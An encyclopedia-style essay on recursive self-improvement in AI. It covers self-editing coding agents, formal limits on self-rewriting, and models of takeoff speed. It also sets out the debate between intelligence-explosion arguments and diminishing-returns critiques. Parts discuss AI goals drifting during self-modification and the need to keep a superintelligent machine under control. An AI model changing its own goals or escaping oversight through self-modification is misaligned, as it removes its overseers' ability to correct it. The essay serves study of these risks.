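# Self-improvement in general intelligence: how deep it can go and how reliable it can be

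## What self-improvement is and what it can change

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is a lasting change a system makes to itself that raises its later performance. It is recursive when the improved system carries out the next round of improvement. The idea began in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. It remained almost entirely theoretical for decades. In the past few years, programs have begun to rewrite parts of themselves with measurable results, so there is now some data on the old dispute over how deep such changes can go and how reliable they remain after many rounds. Depth and reliability are separate questions, and evidence on one does little to settle the other.

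*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a simple example of self-improvement. The agent is a language model (Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of its work) wrapped in Python code that describes the available tools to the model, gives it files and carries out its commands. At first the agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which is slow and expensive.

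In each round, the agent works through a set of programming tasks, and a formula scores it, with half the weight on correct answers, a quarter on cost and a quarter on time. The best-scoring version so far then looks through the records of all earlier versions, picks something to improve, and writes the change into the agent's own code. The new version attempts the same tasks, and if it scores best, it makes the next edit. Early on, the agent wrote itself tools that alter only the relevant lines of a file. Later it added one that finds where a piece of code is defined. Over a run that cost about $7,000, its score on 50 real software repairs rose from 17% to a best of 53%.

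The language model itself never changed. Every gain came from the code around it.

### The layers of a system

That code is one of several places where a system can alter itself. From shallow to deep:

1. A single answer. The model drafts, criticises the draft and revises it. The answer gets better and the system stays as it was, since the next question meets the same model and the same code. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, treat this as a starting point and do not count it as lasting improvement unless something reusable changes too.
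2. The harness, meaning the code around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and search. Robeyns and colleagues worked at this layer.
3. The weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets and that hold what it has learned. In a method called STaR, the model writes out chains of reasoning, a filter throws some away, and training on the rest alters the weights.
4. The architecture and the training method: how the network is laid out, and the procedure that sets its weights. Testing a change here means training a model, which makes each round expensive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe an agent that could in principle rewrite its own training scripts, but they left that out of their experiments because of the computation it needs.
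5. The improver, the part of a system that proposes, tests and accepts changes. A program called STOP, for instance, edits the very program that it uses to improve code.

Other papers include more levels of self-improvement. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) puts hardware at the lowest level and the system's goals at the highest. Liu and colleagues add the environment, which is the stock of tasks on which an agent practises.

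A deeper layer does not guarantee a bigger effect, and the layers overlap. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, distinguishes the learner from the improver by how a system uses a component, not by what the component is made of. The same weights belong to the learner when the model repairs someone's software and to the improver when it plans its next edit to itself. This overlap is why so much of the early work uses coding agents, since editing an agent's code is itself a coding task. Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption that a higher score on coding tests means a better self-modifier, though this may be false.

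### One line of notation

Liu and colleagues compress the whole process into an equation:

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

The superscript $k$ is the version number. $X^{(k)}$ is version $k$ of whatever changes, which may be an answer, the harness, the weights, the environment or the improver. $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback, which may be test results, error messages, a person's comments or another model's evaluation. $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver, which takes the current version and the feedback and returns the next version, $X^{(k+1)}$. In the coding agent, $X$ is the Python code, $\Phi$ is the archive of earlier scores, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the best version so far together with the scoring formula that its human designers wrote.

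Most of the argument depends on the superscript $(k)$ on $\mathcal{I}$, which marks the improver used in round $k$. Applying the equation once gives a single improvement. Applying it many times with the same improver, so that $\mathcal{I}^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ throughout, gives a series of improvements, which may be long and valuable. Improvement is recursive only if the improver itself changes and the changed improver carries out the next round.

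People who build these systems do not always distinguish between the two. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, call their loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But a separate agent, built by people, did all the editing in their main run, so by the definition above they produced a series. The coding agent of Robeyns and colleagues is a mixed case, because its best version proposes the next changes while the scoring rule people wrote stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues likewise let agents edit themselves but fixed the procedure that chooses which ones do so.

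Published definitions of self-improvement range from loose to strict. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies the term to any system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised version to work and to improve further. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also requires each successor, the version that results from an accepted change, to be better at improving than the version that produced it. The successor must make a comparable further improvement with strictly less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must hold over several generations.

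Under the severe version, a process that meets the criterion indefinitely must eventually produce larger gains. Work comes in whole steps, so if the first improvement took $w_0$ steps, the number of steps needed for an equally large one can fall at most $w_0 - 1$ times.

Under the middle definition, the improved system only has to carry out the next round of improvement, which may not go any better than the last. Liu and colleagues describe measuring whether it does by giving the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same resources, then comparing what each produces.

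### Whose self?

The "self" in self-improvement can include more than a single program and its source code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the feedback mathematically, treats an entire AI research and development system, including its human researchers, as the unit that improves. Better models make the researchers more productive, which helps them build better models.

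In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) sort such loops by what passes from one generation to the next. "Genetic" loops pass on the design of the AI system, while "memetic" loops pass on knowledge and data, as when one model's output becomes training material for its successor. "Cooperative" loops work through division of labour, where specialisation frees resources that a group of agents can put into more specialisation. Their human example is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm, no matter what books he owned. They think weak loops that still involve people are arguably running already, such as AI-assisted chip design and the automatic tuning of training settings.

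Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on what counts as the system. If the system is a whole laboratory, including its people, models and machines, then it is ordinary practice for the improved system to carry out the next round of improvement. The bar is far higher if the system is the AI alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and states that "We are not there yet".

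### Three meanings of "fundamental"

The claim that AI can (or cannot) improve itself fundamentally is equally ambiguous. "Fundamentally" may mean that the improver itself changes, that the system becomes able to solve problems it could not solve before even in principle, or only that it does the same things enough faster, or with enough fewer resources, to matter.

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, separates nearly the same three properties and makes the one about reach exact. Let $A$ stand for the sources of answers that a system can consult. Then $\mathcal{C}(A)$ is the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program with access to $A$ can decide, given unlimited time and memory. A successor with resources $B$ has greater reach in principle only if it keeps everything in $\mathcal{C}(A)$ and also decides some problem $D$ outside it. In symbols,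 where $\leq_T$ means "can be computed from":

$$D \not\leq_T A, \qquad D \leq_T B, \qquad A \leq_T B$$

Lu shows that self-rewriting alone cannot achieve this. However often a system revises its solver, its tests and its improver, every resulting problem-solver stays inside $\mathcal{C}(A)$ as long as the revising is itself a computation that draws only on $A$. This is because a program that changes is still text, and one fixed program, an interpreter, can read that text and run it. A single unchanging program could therefore have done everything that the whole line of successors does.

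Lu says plainly that the theorem sets no ceiling on practical improvement. $\mathcal{C}(A)$ takes no account of time, so it includes both problems that need a minute and problems that need a billion years, and turning the second kind into the first would not extend a system's reach. An experiment could not show a system solving a problem outside $\mathcal{C}(A)$ either, because Lu also proves that any finite collection of answers fits both some problem inside $\mathcal{C}(A)$ and some problem outside it. Test scores can provide evidence about speed, cost and whether a revised improver does better, but not about reach in this strict sense.

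In a looser sense, a system's reach is the range of tasks it actually completes within a realistic budget, and experiments do help in studying this. A higher score can still mislead, because the system may be succeeding more often at tasks it could already do sometimes rather than completing tasks it had never completed. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points to harness experiments that separate these two sources of improvement.

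### Three meanings of "reliable"

Reliability also has more than one meaning. The simplest is that the changes a system accepts are real gains and not the result of luck or a flawed test. Turchin gives an example from chess programming, where confirming that a new engine is 1% better than the old one takes more than 10,000 games. Even if two engines are identical and no games are drawn, a given engine will win at least 5,050 of 10,000 games about one time in six. Self-improving agents usually get far fewer trials. On the 50 software repairs, three successive versions of Robeyns and colleagues' agent scored 44%, 27% and 53%. A single rise or fall in those scores doesn't establish whether the edit behind it helped.

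A real gain may not last. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* collects cases in which early gains reversed, and others in which a system's behaviour did not get worse even though it lost underlying knowledge. Liu and colleagues add that successive edits can interfere with one another. Turchin expects these problems to grow as systems become more complex, because there are more internal states in which a fault can go unnoticed, and a system that skimps on testing will carry its bugs forward.

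The remaining sense concerns aims. A system could pass every test of ability, keep every gain, and still end up pursuing a different goal from the one it started with. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) traces this worry to early theoretical work on whether an agent can preserve its objectives while it modifies its own code. Turchin thinks an AI would probably not change its final goal on purpose. The goal could still drift when a new architecture forces the system to encode it again. An error at that point is especially hard to undo because, unlike an ordinary bug, it changes the goal the system uses to spot errors and judge repairs.

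### Takeoff, and four views of it

The depth and reliability of self-improvement affect how quickly AI might surpass human ability. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and it can be fast or slow. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades.

How sudden a takeoff looks depends on where the measurement starts as well as on how fast AI improves. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an alternative measure by the researcher Tom Davidson. It covers the time from when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can automate all of them. This period starts well before human-level AI, so a takeoff that looks sudden by the usual definition may look gradual by Davidson's.

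Fast progress also doesn't prove that AI is improving itself. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), larger investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), all of which could come from people.

There are four competing views of what self-improvement would add. The first is that each gain in ability makes the next easier to find, so progress accelerates. The second is that the easy gains come first and each later one is harder to find, so progress levels off. The third, which draws on the physicist David Deutsch, is that a human mind is already a universal explainer, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, and that redesign could give it only more knowledge, speed and memory. The fourth, which concerns reliability, is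 that mistakes or drift in its aims will eventually ruin a system that keeps changing itself, because it cannot verify its successors well enough, by proof or by testing, to prevent this.

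## The view that self-improvement feeds on itself

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the original argument in a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
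4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People often leave out this proviso when they quote him, but Gizmodo's account of his life includes it.

Step 3 follows from the first two, but step 4 needs further argument. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) supplies part of it. If people designed the first such machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Because it is a better designer than people are, it can design a machine better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the machine it builds. But this doesn't establish how much better each machine is than the last. A series of machines scoring 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on would improve forever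 without reaching 2.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers, a philosopher, rebuilt the argument so that critics could see which step they had to reject. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Then:

1. There will be AI, before long.
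2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, a lack of interest, or active prevention. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not require anything close to an overnight takeoff.

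The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise. Call the first AI+ system $AI_1$ and its creator $AI_0$, and let $\delta$ be the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers's argument requires that every system at least $\delta$ more intelligent than its creator can build one at least $\delta$ more intelligent than itself. He justifies this with the proportionality thesis, according to which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

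Chalmers thinks this is the most promising place to attack. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain over the first system would be only about 21%.

The thesis needs to hold for only one kind of system and a limited number of steps. If each generation were 5% more intelligent than the last, a hundred generations would multiply intelligence by about 130, more than the factor of 100 that Chalmers offers as an example of superintelligence.

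The argument doesn't require the concept of intelligence. It can start from any ability that helps a system build successors with more of that same ability, and programming is a plausible candidate. If that ability grows explosively, so will whatever correlates with it, while other capacities stay behind. Chalmers finds such growth easier to believe of the capacity to do science than of the capacity to be happy.

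### A designer that can redesign itself

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked to evolution and the history of technology to see whether anything in the world behaves as the proportionality thesis requires.

Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors for millions of years by the same blind method, mutation and recombination followed by differences in survival. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so fairly steady selection pressure seems to have produced fairly steady gains. But the process made no use of those gains, since the intelligence of *Homo erectus* played no part in choosing the next mutations.

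Human culture has a similar gap. People used what they gained from agriculture, science and computing to produce more tools and more knowledge, but they could not give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for those neurons to run. Writing and scientific method did change how people think, but the brain itself stayed much the same. In the notation used earlier, $X$ improved enormously while the core of the improver, $\mathcal{I}$, hardly changed.

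An AI able to rewrite its own software would not have this limit. Yudkowsky suggests taking the curve that relates design effort to the intelligence it produces, and feeding that intelligence back in as design effort. The result should be "bottleneck or breakthrough". A system too weak to find worthwhile changes stalls unless someone helps it, while one that is strong enough improves at an increasing rate. Few systems should stay in between for long.

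The process also doesn't need Good's starting point. Natural selection produced human beings even though it cannot write a computer science paper. In 2013 Yudkowsky guessed that the threshold lies well above an improved optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) and well below a fast AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, working on many lines of research in parallel.

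The fossil evidence is thin given how much the argument relies on it. Yudkowsky concedes that it is hard to quantify, that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period, and that the difficulty curve for engineers almost certainly differs from evolution's. The evidence does count against the specific claim that every equal step in intelligence must be exponentially harder than the last, but it can't show how steep the curve is for AI research.

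### Effort divided by resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, expressed the contest as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom expected optimization power to rise because AI near the human level would attract money and researchers, and then begin contributing design effort of its own. At a point Bostrom calls "crossover", the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement.

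Bostrom also thought resistance to improvement might fall. One last insight could make many existing pieces work together, a newly capable AI could read the whole internet, or its owners could buy more hardware. He therefore thought the move from human-level AI to superintelligence would more likely take minutes to years than decades.

Two of those reasons are weaker now. Language models absorbed much of the internet in reaching their present abilities, and their developers already spend enormous sums on hardware. The guide's discussion anticipated this, arguing that developers would use up any easy source of improvement before reaching the human level. The argument now depends mostly on rising effort. It also requires that resistance not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, an assumption the guide says the chapter leaves unstated.

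Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom, shows how much depends on that assumption. Let $I$ be intelligence and $R$ resistance. The system contributes effort $\alpha I$, and outside researchers contribute a fixed amount $\beta$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{R}$$

If $R$ is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ instead rises linearly with intelligence, doubling $I$ eventually doubles both the effort and the resistance. The two cancel, so intelligence grows by the same amount each year.

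Even in the exponential case, each doubling of intelligence takes as long as the one before. Doublings come faster only if resistance falls or effort grows faster than intelligence does.

### When a gain replaces itself

All these arguments depend on one condition. A gain has to lead to enough further gain to replace itself.

In the simplest version, each unit of gain produces $k$ further units in the next round. The first unit produces $k$, those produce $k^2$, and for $k$ below 1 the total is

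$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.5$, the total is 2, so all the later rounds together add only as much as the first. With $k = 0.9$, it is 10. With $k = 1$, every round adds as much as the first, and the total has no limit. When $k$ is above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

Some real feedback loops are far below the threshold. The website *Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Eurisko, a decades-old program that could modify its own problem-solving rules. Some of its changes helped it make a few more, but then the process petered out. *Superintelligence 6* describes a hypothetical case in which Google makes search 10% faster and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback effect too small for anyone to notice.

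Yudkowsky borrows $k$ from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. In the first self-sustaining reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly because the reaction would have died out without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerged late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring $k$ to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

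So $k$ determines whether a reaction sustains itself, while the delay strongly affects its speed. Delay matters in investment too. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100 times the original sum after a year with one that returns 1.001 times the sum after an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second grows to more than 6,000 times the original sum in a year. This is a large part of why he expects an AI to prefer rewriting its code to building chip factories.

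### The research version and the returns parameter

It is hard to measure $k$ for intelligence because intelligence has no agreed unit. Chalmers notes that an explosion on one scale can disappear on another, such as a logarithmic one. Later researchers have mostly turned to software efficiency, $S$, which is easier to measure. It is the amount of AI work of a given quality that a fixed stock of chips can do.

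A standard way to model it comes from the economics of growth, where research drives progress and also gets harder as it proceeds. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, derive their simulation from a model of this kind. In its simplest form,

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,E^{a}\,S^{-b}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, $E$ is research effort, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $a$ is the return to effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by $2^a$, which is less than 2 if $a$ is below 1, as it might be if, for instance, researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $b$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves.

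While people do the research, $E$ depends on hiring. Suppose AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many equally good AI researchers, so $E$ rises in step with $S$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,S^{\,a-b}$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, software efficiency grows faster as the software improves. The usual measure of this is the returns parameter, $r = a/b$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This definition is exact when effort has been growing at a steady rate. Growth accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and slows when it is below.

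Each doubling of $S$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{a-b}$, so it multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by $2^{b-a}$. Take $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$, which makes $r = 1.2$. Each doubling then takes $2^{-0.1}$, or about 0.93, of the time of the last. Keep $a$ at 0.6 but let ideas get harder faster, with $b = 0.75$. Now $r = 0.8$, and each doubling takes $2^{0.15}$, or about 1.11, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases:

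| Time needed, in years | $r = 1.2$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 0.93 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Tenth doubling | 0.54 | 1 | 2.55 |
| First ten doublings together | 7.5 | 10 | 16.7 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With $r = 0.8$, software still reaches that level and keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. This is a milder failure than $k$ below 1, where the total gain is finite, because each round of a chain reaction depends only on the previous round's gain, whereas AI researchers keep working even if their latest discovery was small.

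Progress can also be very fast when $r$ is low. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings at $r = 0.8$ would take under 17 months. A forecast therefore needs to estimate both how fast progress is and how much it is accelerating.

At $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into about 15 years. Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the argument was more extreme: computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more, then after another six months, and reaches infinity after four years in total. (Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.) No physical process reaches infinity, so the equation has to fail at some point. Davidson and Houlden therefore include in their simulation how far software is from its effective limits, as well as diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel.

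If AI does all the research, its effort grows in step with its software, and $r$ stays above 1, it follows mathematically that progress accelerates for as long as those conditions hold. But the values of $a$ and $b$ are facts about AI research that have to be measured rather than derived. People who expect progress to level off think $r$ is below 1, or soon will be.

Training time also limits how fast AI can improve itself, because training a model can take months however clever the researchers are. Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so these could get steadily shorter as other steps speed up. That is a reason to think the delay can shrink, though not to zero.

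### Losses and delays between rounds

Mikhail Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes two things that the simple equation leaves out: gains that go missing between one round and the next, and the time a round takes. The result is a threshold much like the one for $k$. Using $G$ for the strength of the feedback,

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi\, G}{\sigma}$$

$G$ is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got lost. $\chi$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that increase that survives, and $\sigma$ is how fast research gets harder. Small gains grow from round to round when $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. Tom Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at a closely related threshold in July 2026.

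Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, so $G$ and $\sigma$ correspond to $a$ and $b$. With constant values, $\mathcal{R}$ is therefore $\chi r$. For example, at $r = 1.2$, losing a fifth of each gain lowers $\mathcal{R}$ to 0.96, which ends the acceleration.

A self-improvement loop loses gains when the AI's research output fails evaluation, can't be run safely, or never makes it into the next system. Reliability therefore affects how deep self-improvement can go, since a loop that produces many false improvements needs a higher $r$ to sustain itself. Removing people from the loop doesn't necessarily reduce these losses, because a fully autonomous laboratory may lose much more than one whose staff check AI-written work efficiently.

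Delay doesn't change the threshold, but it limits the speed. Suppose $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.2 and each round, from a gain to the better research it makes possible, takes half a year. A system that gets slightly ahead of its expected path can multiply that lead by at most about 1.2 every half-year, so the lead takes at least about 1.9 years to double. More computing power brings the system closer to that limit but cannot raise it unless it also shortens the round or strengthens the feedback. A fixed delay also removes the impossible infinity from the $r = 1.2$ case, because researchers in any round have only the tools from earlier rounds.

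Burtsev also simulated the model with research getting harder as it approached a fixed limit. In a run where $\mathcal{R}$ never reached 1, feedback still brought human-level AI forward by 2.7 years and superintelligence by about 22, compared with no feedback. In the run with the strongest feedback, the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence shrank from 72 years to less than half a year. $\mathcal{R}$ then fell back below 1 as research neared the limit. A new scientific idea could move the limit and set off another burst of progress. These runs illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts, because no one has yet directly measured how strong the feedback is or how quickly research gets harder.

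A loop can also sustain itself across several organisations when it could not within any one of them. Suppose each unit of gain at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further gain there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they produce 1.1 units of further gain for every unit, so measurements taken inside either one would miss the acceleration.

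## The view that returns shrink and progress levels off

Most sceptics about runaway self-improvement accept much of the case for it but deny that self-improvement leads to an explosion. Walsh (2016) predicted in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that machines would reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued that civilisation has been improving its own intelligence for a long time in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion".

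In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) places the burden of proof on the hypothesis's defenders. They claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2% a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. Defenders therefore tend to assume faster growth, and one of Bostrom's models reaches a thousandfold gain after 17.9 months and infinity after 18. Similar models have misled people before. A 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed, and the projection Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

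It is fair to demand strong evidence for such a strong claim. But Chalmers's argument requires only a limited number of steps, and doubts about endless acceleration don't rule out a burst that makes software a thousand times as efficient before dying out. That would still be an enormous event.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one.

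The best-known evidence comes from four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, split growth into two factors:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

If growth holds steady while the number of researchers climbs, research productivity must be falling. Moore's law is a good test because the growth rate hardly changed for decades, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, a fall in productivity of about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). They also found falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms.

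Thorstad grants that AI researchers would cope better with one cause of diminishing returns, the growing mass of knowledge that a researcher has to master. But returns also diminish because the easier discoveries are made first, and this is a feature of the problem that affects any researcher, human or AI.

A reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is over 32 million times as dense as it was, and the next doubling adds that many times as much density as the first one did, so it unsurprisingly takes more people. Measured in transistors, each researcher now achieves far more than in 1970. Productivity has fallen only when measured in percentage gains. Percentages are the right measure for asking whether exponential growth can continue, but "falling productivity" doesn't mean that researchers are getting less done.

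### Effort against difficulty

Falling returns don't determine whether progress accelerates, because effort may rise faster than difficulty. Moore's law shows how much the two questions can differ. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips rose about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, so the returns parameter $r$ is roughly 5.

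So chip research, the most famous case of ideas getting harder to find, is far above the threshold of 1. If chips had done the research themselves, and doubling their density had doubled the research effort, progress would have sped up even as ideas got harder to find. Progress stayed steady because the extra effort came from people, whom the industry had to hire and pay.

Thorstad uses the same history against Bostrom, who inferred from Moore's law that resistance to improvement falls as systems get better. Bostrom assumed that effort had stayed roughly constant, but it had risen eighteenfold. Thorstad's correction is right but changes little on its own. By 2014 the yearly gain in density was about three million times the 1971 gain, for 18 times the effort, so resistance as Bostrom defines it had still fallen enormously.

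Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his further claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware improves. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If research ability behaves the same way, a loop that runs through hardware is much weaker than the figure of 5 suggests.

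The gains look linear partly because of the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The software version of the argument also relies on more AI researchers rather than more intelligent ones, and the chess results can't show how much more work a larger number of researchers would get done.

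Diminishing returns also don't imply a ceiling on progress. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), a point-by-point response to Walsh, gives the example of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which eventually passes any number although every term is smaller than the last. The example gives little support to an intelligence explosion, though, because the sum grows very slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20.

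### Bottlenecks and limits

A process can also stall because one part of it doesn't speed up. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the whole runs only ten times as fast. Thorstad expects AI research to contain many such parts. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, a new chip plant costs billions of dollars, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet likewise argues that when one part of a self-improving system speeds up, another becomes the bottleneck.

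Yudkowsky considered how bottlenecks limit AI progress in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had only today's computers for their experiments, progress might speed up fiftyfold. If the computers were a thousand times faster and people thought at their usual pace, it might speed up fivefold at most. These are guesses, but they illustrate how a bottleneck can shrink a speed-up without necessarily removing it. People also work around bottlenecks once they know where they are.

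Physical law sets limits too, and Walsh adds the limits of computation, since no amount of extra speed makes an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy answers that a machine can far outthink people without solving such problems. It is still an open question how far above human intelligence the limits are. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are close to the limit, and little reason to think that it must be far beyond them.

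### Being good at a task and being good at improving

Walsh thinks one of the strongest objections is that the usual argument confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. Chalmers had written that if machine learning produces human-level AI, people will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and so go further. Walsh questions this because a system that learns to understand text or prove mathematical identities has not learned to improve its own learning algorithm. By 2016, deep learning had transformed speech recognition and computer vision, but deep learning itself had improved only through slow work by people. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

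Thorstad finds the same confusion in Chalmers's evidence. To show that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design, Chalmers compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. But many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being as good at designing machines. Turing is also a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries still remained.

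Yampolskiy replies that a machine better than people at everything would be better at AI research too. That follows from the definition, but AI might become superhuman at many other things before it became good at research. Yampolskiy himself calls this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. The version of Chalmers's argument that starts from design ability instead of intelligence avoids the objection, but someone has to show that gains in design ability lead to further gains.

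Walsh's other well-known argument is that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Speed alone isn't intelligence, and neither are extra copies. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that an AI might also have more powerful mental representations, and so think better as well as faster. The dog argument is strongest while AI can't yet do research. Once it can, running more copies, or running them faster, adds research effort.

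### Intelligence outside the brain

Chollet argues that intelligence is constrained mainly by things outside the brain, such as a person's body, upbringing, language, tools and books. A gifted child 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing, in a language of perhaps 5,000 words. If the brain were the limiting factor, he says, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. Improving only the brain would therefore do little, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt does little for a factory's output.

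In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), Chollet adds that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed, alone, an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation might manage it, but civilisation is itself a self-improving system, and Chollet thinks its progress has been roughly linear. By his account, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, and mathematics was moving no faster in 2017 than in 1920. As knowledge grows, researchers train for longer, specialise more narrowly and spend more effort communicating.

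Yudkowsky objects that humans are a poor guide to what other minds could do, because all human brains are similar in size and design. Even the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, he argues, but that was no evidence about what humans could do. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed what human players had worked out over centuries.

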